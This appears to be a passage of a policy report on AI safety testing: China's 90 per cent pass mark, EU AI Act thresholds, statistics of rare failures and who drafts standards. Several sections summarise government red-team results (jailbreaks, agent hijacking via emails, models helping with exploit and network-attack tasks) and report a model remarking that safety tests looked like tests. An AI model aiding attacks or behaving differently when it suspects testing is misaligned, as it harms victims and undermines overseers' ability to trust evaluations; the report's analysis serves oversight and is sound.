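Luck affects whether a model passes only when its underlying rate of safe answers is close to 90 per cent. Suppose the 1,000 questions are independent, the model is equally likely to answer each one safely, and the judges make no mistakes. The number of safe answers then follows a binomial distribution, and the model passes with 900 or more.

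| True share of safe answers | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing two independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 53% | 28% |
| 92% | 99% | 98% |

Real tests depart from these assumptions. Luck matters more if the bank contains near-copies of the same question, because a model tends to get them right or wrong together. But if the bank has only 2,000 questions, luck in the draw matters less, because each check covers half of them.

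The test method also doesn't limit how many times a provider may draw a new sample. On the same assumptions, a model with a true rate of 88 per cent has about a 40 per cent chance of passing one of the checks at least once in 20 tries. The regulator's own tests should catch most companies that try this.

A score of 90 per cent applies to safety-test questions, which most people never ask a chatbot, so it does not mean that one in ten ordinary answers is harmful. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China also define model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing. If a service adds a filter that stops four in five bad answers, users see 2 bad answers per 100 test questions instead of 10.

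A 90 per cent pass mark is weak protection, though, against someone who keeps rephrasing a request for a forbidden answer. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 65 per cent.

### What the average hides

Promotion of terrorism or extremism is one of the 31 risks, and a provider needs at least 50 questions about it. Suppose a question bank has 2,000 questions, 50 of them on terrorism, and a model fails all 50 but answers the rest safely. It would score 97.5 per cent on the whole bank. A model could fail every question on three risks with 50 questions each, score 92.5 per cent, and pass almost every time.

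The rules on the question bank set a minimum number of questions for each risk but no minimum score, so a model can do badly on some risks and still pass. The provider needs 50 questions for each of the 17 risks under political content and discrimination, and 20 for each of the other 14. That comes to 1,130 questions, and in a bank of 2,000 the provider can choose the subjects of the other 870. If it picks subjects that its model handles perfectly, the model can fail 200 of the 1,130 compulsory questions, nearly 18 per cent, and still reach 90 per cent on the whole bank. A bigger bank can make the problem worse, since the minimum for each risk stays the same. In a bank of 10,000 questions, 50 questions on terrorism are half a per cent of the total.

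Twenty questions are also a small sample, because the bank must cover every language and type of content the service offers. For a service that produces text and images in Chinese and English, an even split would give five privacy questions for each combination, too few to reveal much about how well the model protects privacy in English text.

Every failure also has the same weight. An insulting remark about estate agents counts as discrimination by occupation, and it counts against a model as much as a call to bomb a railway station. Chinese researchers have tried a finer scale in *CRiskEval* (2024), a set of Chinese test questions about more advanced dangers, which grades responses at four levels of risk across 21 risk types. It tested 17 models and found that larger ones were more inclined towards risky behaviour. A weighted scale requires somebody to decide how much worse one failure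 is than another, and that judgement is uncomfortable to write down. An unweighted score also makes a judgement, that all failures are equally serious, but leaves it unstated.

### Who chooses the questions and judges the answers

The provider builds the question bank and sets the rules for recognising each risk, so it has a good deal of control over the score.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 80 are plainly unacceptable. Another 40 repeat a stereotype about people from a particular province while explaining where it came from. The model scores 88 per cent and fails if the provider counts these as discrimination, but scores 92 per cent and passes if the provider counts them as education. Both readings are reasonable, and the standard lists regional discrimination as a risk but doesn't settle such cases.

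The difficulty of the questions matters at least as much. A provider can ask bluntly for separatist slogans, which almost any model trained in China will refuse to write, or hide the request in a play about two historians. Both count as questions about separatism, and the rules for the question bank don't specify how many questions must use tricks like the second.

The standard also suggests that providers use a bank of safety questions to improve their models during training and then retest them. This is good engineering, but the standard does not require providers to keep those questions out of the final assessment. A model may do well because its provider used the same questions to improve it. Monthly updates to the bank reduce this problem but do not remove it, because the same provider writes the new questions.

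So even with a fixed 90 per cent pass mark, there is still discretion in choosing the questions and marking the answers. The regulator takes back some of that discretion by testing each service itself before approving the filing. Outsiders can also write a common test. *CHiSafetyBench* (2024) built one around the same 31 categories, taken from TC260's earlier document, and used it to test ten Chinese models, with another language model as the judge.

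DeepSeek has gone further with one of its models by commissioning an outside assessment, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek paid a fee agreed in advance and had no right to revise or veto the findings. Under this arrangement, the company with the most to gain from easy questions does not choose them, but it must still be willing to commission the assessment.

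### What the 31 risks cover

China Media Project (2025) argues that the standard puts the regime's political security first, and contrasts the standard's questions with the usual tests on subjects such as suicide and radicalisation. The list supports this argument, since it begins with subverting state power and includes harm to the "national image", which few other countries would call a safety risk.

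The minimum number of questions is higher for discrimination (450) than for the political group (400), which also includes terrorism, violence and pornography. The list covers radicalisation under terrorism and extremism, and a chatbot that encouraged suicide would fall under endangering someone's physical or mental health. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), which sorts the risks in government rules and company policies into one scheme, calls China's regulations fairly comprehensive.

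The balance favours the state over the individual user. A provider needs only 20 questions on privacy and 20 on personal information, and a model that failed all 40 would lose two percentage points.

The list omits weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Instructions for making a poison could count as a danger to health, but the provider decides whether to ask about poisons. Help with hacking is harder to fit in, because defenders and attackers can use the same code.

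Chinese officials have not ignored these dangers. Sheehan and Singer (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found that TC260's non-binding framework of September 2025 kept the Party's focus on content but also responded to recent advances in AI. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, summarises an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor listed as one of the standard's main drafters. According to that summary, Chinese regulation of the most advanced AI does not require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

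### Independent tests of content risks

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, runs its own safety tests. With the Chinese company Ant Group, it found sensitive content in 6 per cent of the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model produced before answering. A 6 per cent failure rate would meet a 90 per cent pass mark. It is unclear whether the standard's test counts this reasoning as part of the answer.

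In another CAICT test, an unnamed Chinese model's rate of harmful output tripled when testers used prompts designed to provoke it. With the same increase, a model that fails 4 per cent of plain questions would score 96 per cent on them and pass, but would score 88 per cent and fail if every question were provocative.

Political content is difficult to compare across countries because testers disagree about what a failure is. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its Chinese answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Communist Party talking points that CAISI looked for, and its English answers with 7 per cent. CAISI reports a high figure as censorship, but under the Chinese standard an answer that contradicted the Party might count as the failure.

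China's standard requires tests in every language a service supports but sets no separate pass mark for each, so a model could be much less restricted in English than in Chinese and still pass.

### Independent tests of dangerous help

In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek models, the most secure one was on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from a user's task, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). MeriTalk reports that the most recent DeepSeek model tested responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards.

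A newer Chinese model did much better on some of these measures. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tried 31 publicly known attacks for hijacking an AI agent through emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked. GLM-5.2 also refused most of CAISI's 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that each involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, using tools over up to 300 steps. It never refused. The model would have looked cautious if tested only with blunt questions, but the longer tasks showed that it helps with attacks as long as nobody mentions a bad motive. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the US models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese models.

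In these comparisons, CAISI tested the US models with their companies' extra filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers because Z.ai publishes the model for anyone to download. Z.ai's own service might block more requests. However, anyone who downloads the model can leave such filters out and also remove the safeguards trained into it.

A joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by the British and US government institutes gives a better idea of what such help could achieve (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average, with their filters switched off so that testers could measure their full ability. The network had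 no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

In July 2025 CAICT published assessments of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). ChinAI describes these as coding models. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. It expanded its tests in February 2026 to give more attention to risks from the most advanced models, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

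The same newsletter reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that the risk indices on Concordia's monitoring platform had risen severalfold.

The Chinese standard contains no test like the ones in which GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 failed to refuse requests for dangerous help. These testers did not run both the standard and a test for dangerous help on the same model, so the evidence does not prove that a particular model would pass the first and fail the second.

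### The case for a crude number

Despite these gaps, one advantage of a crude pass mark is that it takes little work to check. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each answer, judging 1,000 answers takes about 33 hours, which even a small company can manage.

The 90 per cent pass mark is also easy to enforce. An official who finds 150 bad answers in 1,000 can withhold approval without proving that any of them hurt someone or arguing about whether the company's own idea of acceptable risk is reasonable. A Chinese provider that scores 85 per cent would find it much harder to defend its result than the Korean hiring company and the two European triage companies in the earlier examples, which could each defend almost any limit they chose.

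The claim that such numbers make models comparable is weaker. Companies use different questions and different rules for judging answers, so a model with a higher score may be less safe. The public also rarely sees the scores. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Only 31 had a published safety result that matched the specific model, and only nine of those results were available by launch.

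Requiring 90 per cent on each of the 31 risks would fix the averaging problem, but the test would need more questions than the present minimums. With those minimums, a model that gives safe answers 95 per cent of the time on every risk would pass all 31 parts only about 17 per cent of the time, because a few unlucky answers are enough to fail a part with 20 questions. With 200 questions on each risk, the same model would pass about 96 per cent of the time. The bank would need 6,200 questions, and judging the answers would take one person about 200 hours. That is little work for a company that can afford to train its own model, and it would show whether the model fails an entire category.

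## Can existing AI tests show that a legal duty has been met?

Existing tests can show that an AI system exceeds a limit, but they are much weaker evidence that it is safe. Article 9(8) of the EU AI Act, as worded in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A metric is what the test measures, such as the share of cancers a system misses, and a threshold is the result it must reach. The provider chooses both, and a system that reaches its threshold can still be dangerous.

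### What a provider has to choose

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app that claimed 99.8 per cent accuracy in detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. If 200 of every 100,000 users had melanoma, an app that told every user they did not have it would be right 99.8 per cent of the time but would miss every case.

A provider therefore needs better metrics, such as the share of melanomas the app finds and the share of its warnings that turn out to be melanoma. Improving one often worsens the other, so the provider must decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one cancer. Some developers combine the two metrics into a single score. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues prefer to report them separately, because a combined score hides that decision.

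The choice of test data matters as much. If the provider has several photos of each patient and uses some for training and others for testing, the score is a less reliable guide to how the app will do with new patients. A test set can also contain the right share of women and the right share of Black patients but hardly any Black women, so the provider could overlook a serious weakness in that group.

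The right threshold depends on what care the app replaces or supplements. An app that takes over check-ups from dermatologists should outperform them, but a lower score may be enough for one that only supplements visits to a family doctor. The paper concludes that no single threshold can work for all high-risk uses, although one narrow use, such as apps that replace dermatologists, could have a common threshold.

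The word "probabilistic" also leaves open whether the threshold applies to the test result or to the app's true miss rate. Suppose the provider decides that the app may miss at most 5 per cent of melanomas, and it misses 8 of 200 in the test, or 4 per cent. If the threshold applies to the test result, the app passes. If the provider must be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 5 per cent, the app fails, because a true rate of about 7 per cent could still plausibly give 8 misses. To meet that confidence requirement, the app could miss no more than 4 of the 200. Article 9(8) doesn't specify a level of confidence.

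### Which standards contain numbers

No European standard on accuracy, robustness or bias has a publicly known pass mark. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working well when conditions change, for example when a photo is badly lit.

| Standard | Subject | What is publicly known | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Scope: terms, requirements and guidance for all sectors | Unknown |
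| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Title and start date | Unknown |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) | Robustness of neural networks | Methods for testing and for setting thresholds | Left to the organisation |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Scope: how to assess and treat bias | None in the scope |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Scope: how to select, carry out and interpret evaluations | None in the scope |

JTC 21 split its work on accuracy and robustness into two standards during 2026. In February it was about to send the Commission a single draft covering both, prEN 18229-2. By July that number belonged to a transparency standard, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. DIN's project page for the new accuracy standard, *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives a start date of 4 August 2026, and DIN gives the same date for robustness. JTC 21 can presumably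 reuse much of the old draft, but the two standards that matter most for testing restarted only 16 months before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

The accuracy standard covers every sector (StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*), which makes a common pass mark unlikely. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected the earlier combined standard to focus on procedure too. CEN describes a guide to evaluation methods for computer vision. The bias standard is a 2026 draft, and its scope includes bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and the system's user under their own specification (StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*). If the final text relies heavily on that specification, a provider that never specified equal error rates for men and women could argue that unequal rates are not unwanted bias.

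The draft international standard on robustness requires a threshold but doesn't give one. Under ISO (2025), organisations must set the threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the context and good practice, and justify it in writing. But an organisation that sets no threshold at the start of a project may set one during development, after measuring a baseline. A provider could then see roughly how well its system performs and choose a threshold the system will pass.

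One method in the draft measures how far performance drops under difficult conditions. Suppose one skin app finds 95 per cent of melanomas in good light and 90 per cent in poor light, while another finds 80 and 78 per cent. If the largest allowed drop is 3 percentage points, only the second app counts as robust, even though it finds fewer melanomas in both conditions. The method makes sense only alongside a separate minimum for accuracy.

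*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) argues that the ISO/IEC series on robustness needs additional guidance with practical metrics and thresholds for specific uses. It favours standards that set a performance level and let providers choose the method, but warns that such standards require more technical experts than the committees have. Until the European standards arrive, providers can consult non-binding guides such as the *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

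### Attempts to map the law onto benchmarks

If the benchmarks that researchers already use to compare AI models covered the law's requirements, providers and regulators could run them without waiting for standards.

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, made the first broad attempt to test large language models against the EU's AI Act. They grouped the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and general-purpose models under six principles, such as transparency and fairness, and translated them into technical requirements. They then chose benchmarks for the requirements they could measure and ran them on 12 models. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) puts the number of benchmarks at about 27.

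No model did well on everything. Smaller models generally scored poorly on robustness and safety, and almost all the models scored poorly on fairness and diversity. The privacy benchmarks were often so simple and brittle that their results were inconclusive, and the team found no suitable tool for measuring explainability, which the Act mentions in its recitals.

Guldimann and colleagues concluded that none of the models fully complied with the Act, but warned that their results have no legal force. The Act contains no benchmark scores, so it doesn't establish whether a fairness score of 0.6, for example, is enough. The team hoped to inform the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The final Code, published nine months later, lets developers choose their own tests.

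Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined how much of the Code is covered by popular benchmarks. They took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had a language model sort them by the abilities and tendencies that the Code tells developers to consider. To check the sorting, human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions.

On average, 61.6 per cent of the relevant questions in a benchmark tested whether a model makes things up, and 31.2 per cent tested whether it performs reliably. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

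The percentages depend on how the language model sorted the questions. They leave only 7.2 per cent for everything else, including discrimination, although 30 per cent of the questions come from BBQ, a social bias benchmark. The language model must have put many of those questions under other headings, instead of or in addition to bias. The zeros are more convincing, because multiple-choice questions about school subjects and common sense are unlikely to test whether a model can copy itself.

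The study also left out some relevant tests, so it doesn't show that developers never test for dangerous abilities. It excluded coding benchmarks, and its six benchmarks don't include SecureBio, a set of biology tests that OpenAI and Anthropic used and that the study's own survey lists. But it does show that a company could publish excellent scores on six well-known benchmarks without providing any evidence about loss of control, one of the Code's four compulsory risks.

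The newer *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025, revised April 2026) links the duties for high-risk systems to technical and organisational checks that assessors can carry out, document and compare. This suits the Act better than benchmarks do, because no set of questions can show whether a hospital's staff are able to stop a system.

### Why a good score can mislead

A benchmark may measure something other than what its name suggests. Prandi and colleagues cite research finding that high scores on safety benchmarks often reflect a model's general ability and size. If a more capable model scores better only because it understands the questions better, the higher score doesn't show that the developer made it safer, and its greater ability may make it more useful to an attacker.

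Leaked questions also inflate scores. Suppose a model can answer 80 per cent of new questions correctly, but 300 of the 1,000 test questions were in its training data and it has memorised the answers. It will score about 86 per cent and pass a test with a threshold of 85. Prandi and colleagues cite a study that found signs that many leading models had memorised test questions from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. OpenAI also disclosed that it had trained GPT-4 on data from both. The ISO draft recommends keeping test data independent of training data as far as reasonably practical, but outsiders can't easily check this for a model trained on much of the internet.

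A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the output of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model during safety tests sometimes included remarks that the situation looked like a test. Such remarks make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though they don't prove that the model would behave worse outside the test. Testers can look for a difference by giving a model the same task in an obvious test and in a realistic setting.

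Test results also change with the prompt and the tools a model can use. In the US government's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most blunt requests for help with cyberattacks but none of the ten longer tasks that involved software tools.

The EU's high-risk duties apply to AI systems rather than to the models they are built on. A company that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model adds its own instructions, data and filters, any of which can make the tool safer or more dangerous. The model's benchmark scores are therefore poor evidence that the tool complies, even if the tests were sound.

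### Harms too rare for the sample

Even a perfect score leaves room for rare failures. Suppose a system fails independently with probability p each time someone uses it. The probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with a perfect score, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one at which a perfect score would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

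(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still consistent with the result | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

If a chatbot gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 test questions and people then ask it a million similar questions a day, the test doesn't rule out 3,000 dangerous answers a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test alone can't show that.

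For severe harms, the necessary samples soon become impractically large. Showing that a chatbot gives fatal advice less than once in 100,000 answers takes 300,000 answers without a failure. At two minutes per answer, reviewing them would take one person 10,000 hours, or more than five years of work. Showing that a system meets the aviation criterion of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours would take three billion hours of testing without such a failure.

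The rule also applies to each group separately. If a skin app finds all 1,000 melanomas in a test, but only 50 of them are on dark skin, the app could still miss up to about 6 per cent of melanomas on dark skin.

These limits hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. An attacker, for example, doesn't choose questions at random, so a low failure rate on a random sample doesn't show that a model can resist someone searching for its weaknesses.

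The ISO draft describes ways to estimate the probability of rare failures with fewer trials. One of them, multi-level splitting, divides the path to a failure into stages and estimates the probability of each. Suppose a warehouse robot can hit a person only after it misreads a sensor, then fails to slow down, then fails to stop. If each stage happens in 1 in 100 of the cases that reach it, the overall probability is one in a million, but a tester can estimate each stage's probability with a few thousand simulated trials. The estimate depends on how realistic the simulation is, and it leaves out collisions that happen in other ways. For a chatbot, the stages that lead to a harmful answer are much harder to identify.

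### What the proposed remedies could prove

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. According to AI Standards Hub's *Strategies and roadmaps*, the international standard ISO/IEC 15026-2 already sets minimum requirements for the structure and contents of such arguments, which it calls assurance cases. For the skin app, the provider might argue that the test photos resemble those users take, that none of the test photos were in the training data, that dermatologists labelled them correctly, that the tested version is the one on sale, and that users follow the app's advice.

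This makes weak assumptions easier to find, so an assessor can ask for better evidence on the least certain claim. If the argument needs all five claims and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 77 per cent. A sound safety case can show that the evidence supports the conclusion that the app misses fewer than 5 per cent of melanomas, but not that 5 per cent is acceptable. A provider that writes its own safety case also chooses which objections to answer.

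Independent testing deals better with conflicts of interest and leaked questions. An outside laboratory can write new questions, keep them secret and mark the answers without needing the product to score well. It could also test several products in the same way, so that a regulator could compare them. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing such benchmarks.

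Tests by an independent laboratory have the same statistical limit as tests by the provider. Even if a system gives 1,000 perfect answers, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. The laboratory also needs access to the complete product, because testing only the underlying model can't show how the filters and tools that a company adds affect the result.

Monitoring after release provides far more trials than any laboratory can, and they come from real use. The ISO draft requires organisations to collect representative data regularly and check it against the thresholds they used before release. This can reveal that a hospital's new camera has made a skin app less accurate, or that the original test was too easy.

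Monitoring helps only if someone notices the failures. A person whose melanoma the app missed may not find out for a year and may never tell the provider. If monitoring detects half of all failures, n uses without a report leave a possible failure rate of 6/n instead of 3/n. If it detects one in a hundred, the possible rate is 300/n, so a million uses without a report could include 300 failures.

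Good records make failures easier to trace. The draft European standard on logging, in the sample from iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers events that providers need to record for monitoring after release. Where harm would be irreversible, it requires providers to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. For the skin app, that could mean keeping them for years.

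With monitoring, people may suffer the harm before anyone measures it. A provider can reduce this risk by releasing a product in stages, for example to 1,000 patients whose doctors also examine them, and expanding only if the results stay within the limit. Staged release works well for frequent, reversible errors. It works poorly for finding out whether a model will help someone build a biological weapon, because a single failure could be catastrophic and the person responsible would try to hide it. For such risks, a regulator has to decide before release how much uncertainty to accept.

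## Who writes the requirements, and what say does the public have?

Industry supplies more than half of the known drafters of AI safety standards in both the EU and China. In Korea, a ministry writes the requirements and consults the public. People who bear the risk, such as patients and job applicants, can comment in all three systems, but the groups that speak for them rarely have a vote. China's standards list the organisations that drafted them, while the EU's committee keeps its members' employers confidential.

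### Counting the European committee

JTC 21, which drafts the standards for the AI Act, publishes no list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct one for *Bias baked in* (2025) by searching LinkedIn and other websites, and found 143 people involved in the committee.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
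| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, but most of those companies had only one member. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

The count is incomplete, since the Commission put the membership at more than 200. Consultants also seem more likely than civil servants to report their membership online, because advertising this work can win them clients, though Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias in who reports it.

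The committee's Inclusiveness task group ran its own survey in spring 2025 and got 146 replies from 195 eligible participants, according to ETUC. The European Commission cites this survey in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry as showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. In January 2025, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

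Both counts could be accurate. On Corporate Europe Observatory's list, 65 of the 143 people work for neither a corporation nor a consultancy. If only seven of the 24 consultants described themselves as independent in a survey, that number would rise from 65 to 72, just over half. The dispute may therefore be largely about how to classify consultants, who don't have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

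### Who votes

Experts in the working groups shape the text, but the national standards bodies vote on it. Each body decides its position in a national committee, and a company can join the committee in every country where it has a branch. Membership fees are a small expense for a multinational.

Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half of the places on the French and British AI committees, and 30 of 52 on the Dutch one. Civil society held 4 per cent of the places on the French committee and two of the 89 on the British one.

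Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee has agreed on, which limits their influence, but one member of JTC 21 described how a delegate can abstain in a way that makes everyone else object. Another expert heard very similar opinions from people representing seven countries, then realised that they all had the same line manager. Speakers at JTC 21 meetings give only their name and country, so a chair looking for consensus could easily mistake one company's view for that of seven countries.

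Few of the people on these lists do much of the work. An officer on one national committee estimated that about 20 people follow it and at most five write the standards. Companies that can pay someone to write full time therefore have a large advantage, but a few well-funded specialists in discrimination or patient safety could also have a real influence on the standards.

### What unions and consumer groups can afford

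A 2012 EU regulation gives small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups a right to representation in European standardisation. Four organisations represent them, with EU funding but no vote. The European Commission publishes the organisations' average yearly grants, which have to cover work on standards in every subject, not just AI.

| Organisation | Speaks for | Average yearly EU grant | Part in JTC 21 |
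|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Heads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

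If a specialist costs €100,000 a year including travel, ETUC's grant pays for fewer than four people. The largest grant goes to SBS, the organisation for small firms, some of which sell AI and will have to follow the standards. SBS can correct a bias towards large companies, but it doesn't represent the people the software is used on.

Other groups take part without this status. The November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen had about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries. ETUC lists Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights among those who attended. People from SaferAI, another non-profit, attended as members of their national delegations. This route is useful to civil society because the delegations have votes.

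This route is also hard to find in many countries. The European Commission's *Workstream 3 NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024) reports that 8 of the 14 member states that replied had no office or contact person to help small firms, social groups or academics take part in national standardisation.

JTC 21's process for handling comments also favours people with time. An editor proposes an answer to each comment, and anyone who disagrees has to ask the group to reconsider. The risk management draft attracted more than 400 such requests in late 2025. The group reviewed them on a tight timetable, and a small organisation may not have time to read all the editor's answers. Some meetings on other drafts lasted three or five days. Participants could join online, but experts who travel usually pay their own costs. One non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory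 that it had waited nine months to get access to the documents.

ETUC's experts met in June 2025 to review the drafts on risk and quality management and then sent joint comments to the working group, according to CEN-CENELEC. Outsiders can't find out which comments the group accepted, because its minutes are confidential.

### Reading the drafts

Members of the public can comment on a draft during the public enquiry even if they don't belong to a standards body. They have to obtain the text, which the national bodies sell, and meet their country's deadline, which may be earlier than the European one.

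A court ruling has made finished standards easier to get. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for the non-profits. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there is an overriding public interest in letting people read the law.

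The European Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only after the Official Journal has cited them. Before that they have no legal effect, so it argues that the ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. In her April 2026 letter to the Commission, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman points out that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission's reading is therefore possible, but no court has confirmed it.

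Under this reading, anyone should now be able to get EN 18286, the quality management standard, from the Commission on request, because the Official Journal cited it in October 2026. The draft on risk management stays behind a paywall until the Journal cites it too, and by then comments can no longer change that edition. Companies need the text in time to comply, but a patients' group that wants to object to a clause needs it much earlier, while the draft can still change.

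The Commission's concern about money is reasonable, since standards bodies get part of their income from sales. But a draft open for comment sells for only a short time, and the EU already pays groups to take part in the process. Paying the standards bodies to publish drafts free during the enquiry would probably help more people than a larger grant to any single group.

### A request that the Commission refused

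In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman. The organisation wanted the Commission to publish the names of the experts' employers, make consultants name their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and apply rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

The European Commission refused. It said that applying its own expert groups' ban on conflicts of interest to JTC 21 would exclude AI providers and their technical knowledge. It also said that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that decide their own procedures, and that publication could damage their business. Finally, the Commission said it doesn't hold the information, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

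The point about conflicts of interest is a good argument against excluding companies, but it has little to do with whether to disclose participants' employers. A Microsoft engineer can contribute the same knowledge if her employer is named. The missing information isn't much of an obstacle either, because CEN and CENELEC already have to report to the Commission on how they secured a suitable range of participants, and they could add the employers to that report.

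CEN and CENELEC replied that they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, citing a website, a LinkedIn group and the newsletter that ETUC coordinates, which had about 500 subscribers. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) had cited the standards bodies' code of conduct as a source of transparency. But that code also tells participants not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

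The European Ombudsman ended her inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly before approving them (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions, which it is free to decline.

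### An objection that changed a European standard

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, is the clearest documented case of an objection changing a requirement. An expert who sits on both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies had pushed hard for JTC 21 to use the standard for quality management under the AI Act. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international text was also the editor of the corresponding European project.

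Other experts objected to the text's focus on organisations and to its definition of risk. According to the same expert, nobody had challenged that definition in the international committee. The two sides agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the Act required. The argument delayed the start of the work by more than a year and resulted in a separate European standard, EN 18286.

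The Commission, which decides whether to cite a standard, agreed with the objectors and ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act. It is hard to know whether their argument would have succeeded without the Commission's support. An objection that a limit on risk is too lax would have less support, because the Commission's request lets providers set most limits.

### Taking part in the code of practice

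Independent experts led the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, unlike at JTC 21. Outsiders could also take part more easily. The Commission received 430 submissions at the start, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to join the process.

But only companies that develop these models had their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages from early on", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

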